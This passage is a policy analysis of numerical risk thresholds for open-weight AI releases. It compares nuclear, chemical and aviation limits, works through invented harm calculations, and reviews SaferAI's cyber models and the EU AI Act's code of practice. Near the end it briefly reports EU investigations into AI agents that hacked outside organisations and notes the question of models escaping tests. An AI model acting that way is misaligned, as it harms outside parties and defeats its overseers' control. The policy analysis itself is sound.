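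In 2024 a new environment act replaced this use of the curve with zones around each site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. An evaluation had found that officials and citizens could not easily relate to the curve, according to the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities. The act kept the simpler limit of one in a million.

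### One in a billion flight-hours

Since 1970, American aviation regulations have required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". In the 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put this at one in a billion per flight-hour. That figure appears in guidance on how to show that a design complies, so manufacturers are legally bound only by the regulation's wording.

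Aviation regulators based their numerical limit on accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. For convenience, regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic. They divided the rate of one per ten million hours equally among these, which limited each failure to one per billion flight-hours.

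Test flights could not confirm the result, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts, much as nuclear analysts do. Accidents and near-accidents in the large fleet that flies every day can also reveal a wrong estimate.

### False precision

Critics object that such figures look more exact than they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared the calculated risks of similar American reactors. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, in Tennessee, share a design and an owner, yet the original calculations put the chance of an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as high as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the estimate was only twice as high. The organization also says that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than on paper.

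The diesel generator example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose an analyst realises that contaminated fuel could stop both generators at once, and that this would happen in one emergency in 1,000. The estimated yearly frequency of losing all power rises 11-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.00011. If core damage followed, the plant would go from well within the NRC's benchmark to just outside it, although nothing at the plant had changed. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and assumptions like this one give them many chances to do so.

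American regulators largely accept the point about uncertainty. In 1982 the NRC said that its figures should aid professional judgment, not replace it. Its advisory committee acknowledged in 1987 that analysts could not calculate risk precisely, and told staff to leave an adequate safety margin in the regulations. The committee still thought that regulators and industry would make more consistent decisions with the safety goals than without them. Plants also need several layers of protection whatever their calculated risk, so one bad estimate should not cause a disaster.

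This reply works less well for the Dutch limit, where a small change in an estimate can decide whether someone may build a house. Consultants using different software got significantly different risk estimates, so the government prescribed one manual and one program. This made the results consistent, but any error in the prescribed failure rates will carry over into every assessment that uses them. A binding limit for AI would probably need a prescribed method too, because developers could otherwise choose the one that favoured their release.

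### What carries over to published weights

The nuclear and chemical limits apply to an installation with a boundary. The NRC can measure a mile from the edge of a site, and Dutch officials can draw a risk zone on a map, but published weights have no site. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because a system's capabilities depend on prompts, connected tools and later uses.

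Each installation also has a known operator. According to the NRC, American nuclear plant operators must stay within limits on equipment, procedures and maintenance as part of their licences. A regulator can identify an AI developer and impose conditions on it before it publishes a model's weights, but afterwards anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer's promises don't bind them.

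Engineers can count how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has a comparable record of how often people attempt AI-assisted biological attacks or how much a model helps them.

The most serious difference is that regulators can intervene after a plant or aircraft has entered service. Dutch authorities gave existing sites until 2010 to meet the limit of one in a million. Under their decree, if a better understanding of the risk leads to new calculation rules that put a site over that limit, authorities have five years to bring it back under. Nobody can intervene like this once weights are published, so a limit on them would need a wider safety margin in case a risk estimate proved too low.

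Even good failure data would not settle how to measure the risk of deliberate misuse. In the earlier example, losing both generators was unlikely because they failed independently, but a saboteur would disable both. Attackers look for the weakest point, try again after failing and copy methods that work, so their past success rate may be a poor guide to the next attack. The NRC faced this problem in 1983 with sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, the nuclear risks most like the misuse of open weights. It left them out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring them, and promised to keep them very low without setting a number. The final goals don't cover them either, as a later NRC paper confirms.

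## Calculating the risk that a release adds

In 1983 the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk of sabotage. Some researchers now try to measure a similar risk, the harm that people deliberately do with AI. Their methods produce a sum of money or a number of deaths, which a regulator could compare with a limit. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses, and others are choices that a regulator has to make first.

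### What a regulator would have to specify

The regulator first has to choose a unit of harm. A limit can count deaths or dollars, and Koessler and colleagues note that it can also count dangerous events, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the number of people it would kill, but deciding how much likelihood to accept is harder. The regulator also has to decide which harms to attribute to the model. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, such as losses from a ransomware attack, and exclude indirect ones, such as the lost wages of workers replaced by AI.

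A limit also needs a time period. A biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a twelve-month period could exclude the resulting harm, though it would suit companies' yearly planning. Published weights make the choice harder because they stay in circulation indefinitely. The harm can also happen in any country, so a limit may have to cover the whole world.

The added risk also depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release lets the total risk keep rising, as the earlier discussion of gpt-oss showed. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a developer should also count models that it expects competitors to publish soon. If so, each company could justify a reckless release by predicting that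 the others will be reckless. Koessler and colleagues would also state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The analyst next has to estimate how many people might misuse the model, how often they would try and what they can already do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This gives developers a common way to state their assumptions before they test an open-weight model, but no estimate of how many such attackers exist. Developers know what their models can do, as Koessler and colleagues point out, but governments are better placed to estimate the number of attackers because they hold the intelligence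 on malicious groups.

For each type of attacker, the analyst must estimate the chance of success with and without the model. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the non-profit SaferAI, that such experiments are costly and sometimes infeasible. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets. The analyst must also estimate the harm from each successful attack. A typical figure may be misleading because a few catastrophic attacks can account for much of the total harm.

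The regulator also needs a rule for uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two options. The regulator can require the average estimate of uplift to be below the threshold, or it can require the upper end of the range to be below it.

Finally, someone other than the developer has to check the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and having the regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to produce their own estimates.

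With these choices made, the calculation is a multiplication:

added harm = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm per success × share of extra attacks that would not have happened anyway × years

### A worked example

The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose 200 groups a year each attempt an attack that costs its victims $50 million if it succeeds. A new open-weight model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. Half of the extra successful attacks would have happened anyway, because the attackers would have found similar help elsewhere. The effect lasts three years, until better defences make the model's help worthless.

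The increase of half a percentage point produces 200 × 0.005 = 1 extra successful attack a year. Half of that is due to the release, which comes to $25 million a year, or $75 million over three years.

An analyst would not know the inputs this precisely. The increase in the chance of success might be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percentage point, and the share of extra attacks that would have happened anyway might be anywhere from 90% to 10%. The results at the two extremes are:

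- **Low:** 200 × 0.001 × $50 million × 0.1 × 3 = $3 million
- **High:** 200 × 0.01 × $50 million × 0.9 × 3 = $270 million

The high estimate is 90 times the low one, though only two inputs have changed. If the number of groups could also vary from 100 to 400, the range would widen to between $1.5 million and $540 million.

### Which estimate counts?

Suppose a government limits the added harm from any release to $100 million. The developer reports $75 million and says its model passes. A critic replies that the harm could reach $270 million. They agree on all the evidence, but the limit cannot settle their dispute unless a rule specifies which estimate counts.

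The table shows what different rules would mean for this release, assuming that all values within the two original ranges are equally likely and that the two inputs vary independently.

| Estimate that counts | Added harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median, with half of the possible results on either side | $68 million | Yes |
| The developer's own estimate, with an uplift of half a percentage point | $75 million | Yes |
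| Average of all possible results | $83 million | Yes |
| Level that the harm has a 5% chance of exceeding | $197 million | No |
| Highest possible result | $270 million | No |

On these assumptions, the harm has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding $100 million. A regulator who used the average would be accepting that chance, perhaps without realising it. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount rather than the expected harm. A limit in that form might be a 5% chance of adding more than $100 million in harm, which this release would exceed.

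A safety margin can also change the answer. If the regulator wanted estimates to stay below half the limit, it would refuse the release because $75 million is more than $50 million.

When a range includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend more testing with a larger sample to narrow the range. This would make the estimate of the uplift more precise, since a developer can measure uplift, but it would do little to establish how many of the attacks would have happened anyway, which depends largely on what other companies publish. Even if testing showed that the uplift was exactly half a percentage point, the added harm could still be anywhere from $15 million to $135 million.

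### Crediting the defenders

The calculation so far counts only what attackers gain. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and a developer will want credit for the attacks this prevents.

In the example, two attacks a year succeed before the release (1% of 200), and the release adds half an attack a year, for a total of 2.5. If defenders who use the model stop a fifth of those 2.5 attacks, the total falls back to two and the release adds no harm. If they stop a tenth, the added harm over three years falls from $75 million to $37.5 million.

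The harm a release adds also depends on how quickly defenders respond. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. If defenders in the example needed a year before they could stop a fifth of the attacks, the release would still add $25 million in harm, all in the first year.

If the regulator discounts attacks that would have happened anyway, it should also discount protection that defenders would have had anyway, for instance from a closed model. A net figure can also hide who bears the harm. A release might make a bank with a large security team safer while leaving a small hospital that rarely updates its software more exposed.

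Other benefits, such as cheaper research, do not reduce the number of attacks. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators should always consider benefits when they set a limit, even if those benefits cannot later excuse a company that exceeds it. On that view, prevented attacks belong in the risk estimate, and the value of open research is a reason to choose a higher limit. If research benefits were counted in the risk estimate, a developer could offset almost any amount of harm with optimistic forecasts of scientific progress.

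### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate inputs like these for real attacks. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and expressed the risk as expected damage in dollars per year. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

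To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. Typical steps include getting into a network, gaining more privileges and moving to other machines. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success once the previous one has worked. The whole attack then succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time, more than twice as often.

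Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI, using data from police, government agencies, security companies and the trade press, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each model. Much of the evidence was poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

The researchers then linked the risk to AI ability using two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, made up of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain level. They asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a particular step, how many attackers there would be, and how much damage each success would cause.

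Nine of the 43 experts whom Murray and colleagues approached took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the experts'.

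In the last stage, a computer took one expert at a time, repeatedly drew values from that expert's ranges, and combined them. This produced a distribution of possible damage, which a regulator could use to find the average damage or the chance of exceeding a limit.

### What the models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional rise. In some scenarios, AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed, while in others it mainly led to more attacks or greater damage. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical system able to solve every task in both benchmarks.

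The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This drop is weak evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous. The simulated experts thought the tools of the time could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates. Those ranges left out some of the rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average even where the experts saw little change.

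The ransomware scenario gives the best idea of the uncertainty because it has both human and simulated estimates. The two differed by less than 6% on average for probabilities, but the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

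The human experts also disagreed with one another, particularly about quantities and about more capable AI. A few very high values pulled the average of their results above the range containing the middle half of the outcomes. With a distribution this skewed, a rule based on the average could easily lead to the opposite decision from one based on the median. Some answers also suggest that the task was confusing. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times *lower* with AI than the baseline figure, perhaps without noticing that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

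Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as finding which part of an attack AI helps most. Publishing the numbers also lets critics point to the exact estimate they reject. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, argues that predictions that use words like "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong. OpenAI used that word when it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier.

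### Applying the models to open weights

In SaferAI's models, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed a closed model's safeguards or because they have modified an open model. This assumption suits open-weight releases well, because once weights are published, the chance of getting such access is close to one for anyone with the necessary hardware and skill. For a well-protected closed model, an analyst would multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets this access.

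The baseline is less suitable, because the risk models compare a world where attackers use AI with one where they do not, whereas a regulator needs to know how much risk a release adds beyond that from existing open models. In principle, an analyst could run the calculation with the benchmark scores of the best existing open model, run it again with those of the new model, and subtract the first result from the second. But for two similar models, the difference would probably be small compared with the errors in both estimates. The method also cannot distinguish between two models that solve every task in the benchmarks, even if their real abilities differ widely.

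The nine scenarios also do not add up to a figure for total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues had to define them narrowly so that experts could answer the questions, and covering much more of the risk would take many more models. They also warn that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on the technical foundations of risk modelling, counts SaferAI's work among a small number of publications that provide a method for modelling AI-enabled risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe another approach, which estimates how much AI lowers attackers' costs at the most difficult points of an attack. This reduction might be easier to check than the number of attackers, but an analyst would still have to predict how many more people would attack as a result.

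### Arguments for and against a limit

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for setting risk thresholds despite these problems. Thresholds directly address harm to people outside the company, who have no say in the release. They make it possible to apply the same standard to different dangers, so that a company does not spend heavily on preventing one kind of attack while neglecting a worse one. They make it more likely that somebody acts on a risk estimate. Because a regulator or company sets them in advance, they make it harder to accept whatever risk is later estimated. And they let developers choose how to reduce the risk, so a rule need not prescribe safety measures that may soon be out of date.

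Comparing different dangers is one of the weaker reasons for a limit because, as Koessler and colleagues admit, a company could do that just by estimating them in the same units. The argument for deciding in advance is stronger for open weights, because a developer that talks itself into a release can't withdraw it later. The freedom to choose safety measures matters less, since users can remove many of them.

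Their main argument against such thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen. SaferAI's later results support this objection even for cyberattacks, which are common and far better documented than biological attacks.

Critics also object that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose suppliers are not responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but think regulators can address it by specifying which effects count. They think a limit is most justified where a single event could cause great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. An attack planned with downloaded weights fits this description better than harm from a model that another company has retrained and sold as its own product.

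A third objection is that a limit gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different stages, so that no one person controls the result. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the AI model helps with planning, another with acquiring materials and another with releasing the agent. The developer could still influence the result by choosing which stages to include and how to combine the estimates, so outside assessors would have to check the structure of the risk model as well as its inputs.

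The last objection is that someone has to make value judgments about how much a life is worth, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. Copying another industry's answer would not help much, because the answers vary widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

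### From a limit on harm to a test score

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the main ways AI could cause harm and work out what level of ability would push the risk above that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and developers would test their models against it.

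With the invented figures, a regulator would work backwards from the limit on harm to a test score. If half of the extra attacks would have happened anyway, each percentage point of uplift adds $150 million in harm over three years, so a limit of $100 million permits an uplift of about 0.67 percentage points. Experts would then judge what score on a hacking test corresponds to that uplift. If the regulator cautiously assumed that only a tenth of the attacks would have happened anyway, the permitted uplift would fall to 0.37 percentage points, and the permitted score would fall too.

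This lets experts make the uncertain judgments once, in public, before any particular release depends on them, though it doesn't make the estimate any more reliable. A developer releasing a model would then only have to report a test score, which is much easier to check. The permitted score would need regular revision, because the harm also depends on how many groups attempt attacks.

Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold even if the estimated risk is too high, because the benefits are large or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an inconvenient result. To guard against this, they suggest that a company that exceeds the risk threshold could be required to run more tests or notify a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

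### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues take a stricter position given the same uncertainty. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, set low enough to allow for errors, because waiting for reliable estimates could mean acting only after a disaster. For models intended for open release, they recommend a wider safety margin, such as a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They also advise against counting on safeguards that users can remove.

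Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be wider when the harm is more serious and irreversible, which is consistent with a wider margin for open weights. But "halfway to a human expert" is a capability threshold, so it does not limit the harm directly.

Raman and colleagues are also stricter about the baseline. They accept that comparing a new model with other available models can be informative, but they reject it as the sole basis for a decision. They say an open release must not depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open release, because the total risk could then keep growing. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they recommend a threshold based on comparing the model with sources such as scientific literature, technical manuals and internet archives.

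This choice would reverse the decision in the worked example. Suppose the regulator also counts the harm from attackers who could have got the same help from another AI model. The added harm doubles from $75 million to $150 million, and the release exceeds the $100 million limit. A fixed baseline like this prevents the gradual rise in risk. But it may also lead a regulator to block a release when an equally dangerous model is already available, which would prevent few attacks. A regulator might reasonably use both comparisons, one to limit total risk and the other to judge what withholding this particular model would achieve.

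The Berkeley recommendations contain no numerical limit on risk. The weapons threshold applies when a model is "substantially more useful" than the baseline sources, and Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. They also say that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this wording makes that difficult. Their templates combine a rise in ability with a rise in the likelihood of harm, with letters where the percentages would go. They believe governments should lead in setting the levels, because companies and countries differ in how much harm they would tolerate.

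The review by Ziosi and colleagues found that, as of 2026, developers often left out safety margins and usually judged each danger separately, without a rule for combining them. For example, a release might add $75 million in expected losses from cyberattacks and slightly raise the chance of a biological attack. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop the release or whether a low risk from another danger could compensate.

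Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts disagree from those on which experts seem to agree but practice lags behind. They place building comprehensive risk models in the first group and developers' inconsistent use of acceptance criteria in the second. If they are right, regulators could require common units, baselines and rules for uncertainty well before anyone can reliably estimate the risk of a release. Developers' estimates would still be rough, but outsiders could compare them.

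## The European Union: acceptance criteria without a common number

The EU's AI Act and its code of practice already lay part of the groundwork for a numerical limit. Developers who follow the code estimate the risk of a release, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and justify both to a regulator. The code applies to both open-weight and closed models, but it lets each developer choose how much risk is acceptable.

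### Which open models the Act covers

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

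A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. A more efficient design that uses only 30 billion parameters at a time would need 3.6 × 10^24 on the same data, well below the threshold, even if it performed as well. The threshold can therefore miss a capable open model unless the Commission intervenes.

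The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the figure or add measures of capability. The Commission has that power, but the text of 27 July 2026 still used 10^25.

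Open-source developers get a partial exemption, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer then doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. According to the accountancy firm BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a developer outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

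A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Its developer has to do everything the developer of a closed model does, including testing for misuse, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from hackers.

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change these rules. The official text marks no changes in Articles 51 and 53. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the amendment mainly delayed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or border control, and banned apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the amendment was still being negotiated, that the delay would not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

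### How a developer sets its own criteria

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. The chapter on systemic risk, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the relevant part here.

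A company that signs must write a Framework describing how it manages risk. For each systemic risk, the Framework must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps risk acceptable.

The tiers must describe what a model can do. They "may additionally incorporate" estimates of risk, but these can't replace the description of capability. A company can use a different kind of criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four risks that the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation. These include the dangers most often raised about open weights, so companies must set capability thresholds for those dangers and can choose whether to add risk thresholds.

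In practice the tiers may contain no numbers. An early METR template, based on a draft of the Code, describes an unacceptable tier for hacking in terms of the cyberattacks a model can carry out on its own. METR offers this as sample wording that companies can change.

Separately from the tiers, the company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The Code allows three kinds of answer, with these examples:

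- a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
- a pair of numerical ranges, written "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage"

Only the last could be compared with a numerical limit, and like the Berkeley templates it has letters where the numbers would go.

The Code also requires the company to leave an "appropriate" safety margin, which must allow for three possibilities: the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. All three are especially likely once the weights are public. Unlike the Berkeley recommendations, the Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

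If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable, but that fixing that level beforehand stops them from adjusting it to suit a particular release.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does not choose the limit either. It receives the full Framework within five business days of the company confirming it, and can question whether the tiers and margin are appropriate. That gives it some influence over the limit, but the Code contains no figure for it to enforce.

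### Comparison with a safe model

The Code accepts a version of the argument that a release is no worse than what already exists. A company can skip some steps, including outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small increases that add no material risk. It also must not create a materially different way of causing harm or have any other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

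The Code limits the choice of reference model much more than OpenAI and Moonshot did in their comparisons. The model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its developer must have completed a full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office. The company making the comparison also needs enough information about the reference model. The Code presumes it has enough only if it built that model or has everything it would need to assess it fully. Downloading a rival's weights would rarely provide that much information.

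A developer would probably also struggle to use its own closed model as the reference for an open release. Even if the two models score the same on tests, users can remove the open version's guardrails, and the Code lists both a model's release method and the ease of removing its guardrails as sources of risk.

These conditions make it harder for risk to rise through many small steps. A new model can become the next reference only after its developer has fully assessed it and found the risk acceptable. The developer's tiers therefore limit the total risk, as long as the developer doesn't change them.

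A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows it is dangerous. Companies that relied on it then have six months to find another or to complete the steps they skipped. For an open model, an assessment done at that point would come too late to affect the copies people already had.

### What changes when the weights are public

The same chapter covers open and closed models, but a few of its provisions work differently for open ones.

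When the Code refers to a model, it generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Testers must try to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and check whether the safeguards survive retraining. OpenAI did similar testing on gpt-oss. This testing is especially important because people who modify a model become legally responsible as providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a user removes a model's refusals, the original provider's assessment may be the only one that covers the result.

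**Safeguards** must suit how the company distributes the model. One of the Code's examples is holding back the weights at first, as Z.AI did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

A company must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them. It also doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This second exemption is a marginal-risk rule with no number, and it applies only to theft, so it doesn't excuse the company from assessing the release.

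Companies must keep gathering information after release. For downloaded weights, this can mean looking for signs of misuse in public forums, software repositories and known malware. Özcan and colleagues conclude that the Code steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

The Code makes no similar adjustment to its timetable. A company must give the AI Office its report on the model, including its reasons for finding the risk acceptable, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with those reasons without delay. This may be early enough for a closed model, since the Office can still have the company change or withdraw it. But an open model's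 weights cannot be recalled once they are released, and the Office may first read the argument for releasing them that same day.

### One release, step by step

Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 operations and notifies the Commission that the model exceeds the compute threshold. The Code requires the company to have its Framework in place within four weeks of this notice and at least two weeks before release.

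The company bases its tiers for hacking on the share of simulated attacks on a corporate network that a model completes. The top tier starts at 50%, and the company commits not to publish the weights of any model that reaches it. It sets a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so the working limit is 40%.

With its refusals intact, the model completes 12% of the attacks. The company's own team removes the refusals and adds hacking tools, which raises the rate to 36%. Independent testers, whom the Code normally requires, build better tools and raise it to 43%. The model is still below the top tier, but no longer by the required margin, so the company can't publish it.

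The company also has to estimate the risk. It puts the yearly chance that the model contributes to a major attack at 2% to 10%, and the damage at €50 million to €500 million. Multiplying the low values and then the high values gives an expected damage of €1 million to €50 million a year. The company could have written "moderate" instead of using numbers. The Code has no clause on whether €50 million a year is too much, and the company's decision depends on the 43%.

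The company could now offer the model only through its own servers, where it can monitor users, and assess that release separately. It could also remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, and retrain the model. Suppose it retrains and the outside testers now get 37%. The company declares the risk acceptable, sends its report to the AI Office and publishes the weights the same day.

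The company could have reached the same result more easily by revising its Framework to cut the margin from 10 points to 5. This would have raised the working limit to 45% and allowed it to publish the original model. It would have had to justify the change and record it in a log that the AI Office receives, and the Office might well have objected. But a rival that had chosen 5 points from the start could have published the original model without changing anything, and the Code gives no reason to prefer one margin over the other.

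Three months later, somebody releases a free tool that raises the model's score from 37% to 52%. The company can stop distributing the weights, update its report and warn people, but anyone who has a copy can still combine it with the tool. The margin was the only protection against this, and it allowed for a rise of 10 points, not 15.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

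The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests on safety, outside testing and monitoring, and another on copyright and training data. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

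Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some of the companies that received requests were Chinese, but the Commission has not named them. So it is unclear whether the Office has asked a developer such as DeepSeek or Z.AI to justify publishing its weights. A request also does not mean that the Office has found that a company broke the law.

In the cases that have become public, the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not over published weights. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. These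 inquiries could still influence what the Office accepts as a good assessment.

Official guidance has begun to add detail to parts of the Code. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk, with a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. It does not address how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission could publish similar guidance on risk tiers.

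The Code's reach among open-weight developers is uneven. Arab 48 names five signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which all publish the weights of some models. None of the five is Chinese, though the list is only a selection. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that Chinese model developers stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, and that European businesses are increasingly adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap and run locally. Any developer that places such a model on the EU market has to obey the Act, but one that hasn't signed the Code has not committed to setting tiers or a safety margin in the way the Code describes.

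### The four tests

Three parts of the European system could look like a numerical limit on open-weight risk, and each fails for a different reason.

| | A number? | Measures risk? | Covers open weights? | Officially adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10^25 figure in the Act | Yes | No, it measures computation | Yes | Yes |
| The Code's rules on tiers and acceptance | No | In part, through the required estimates | Yes | Arguably, as an official way to comply |
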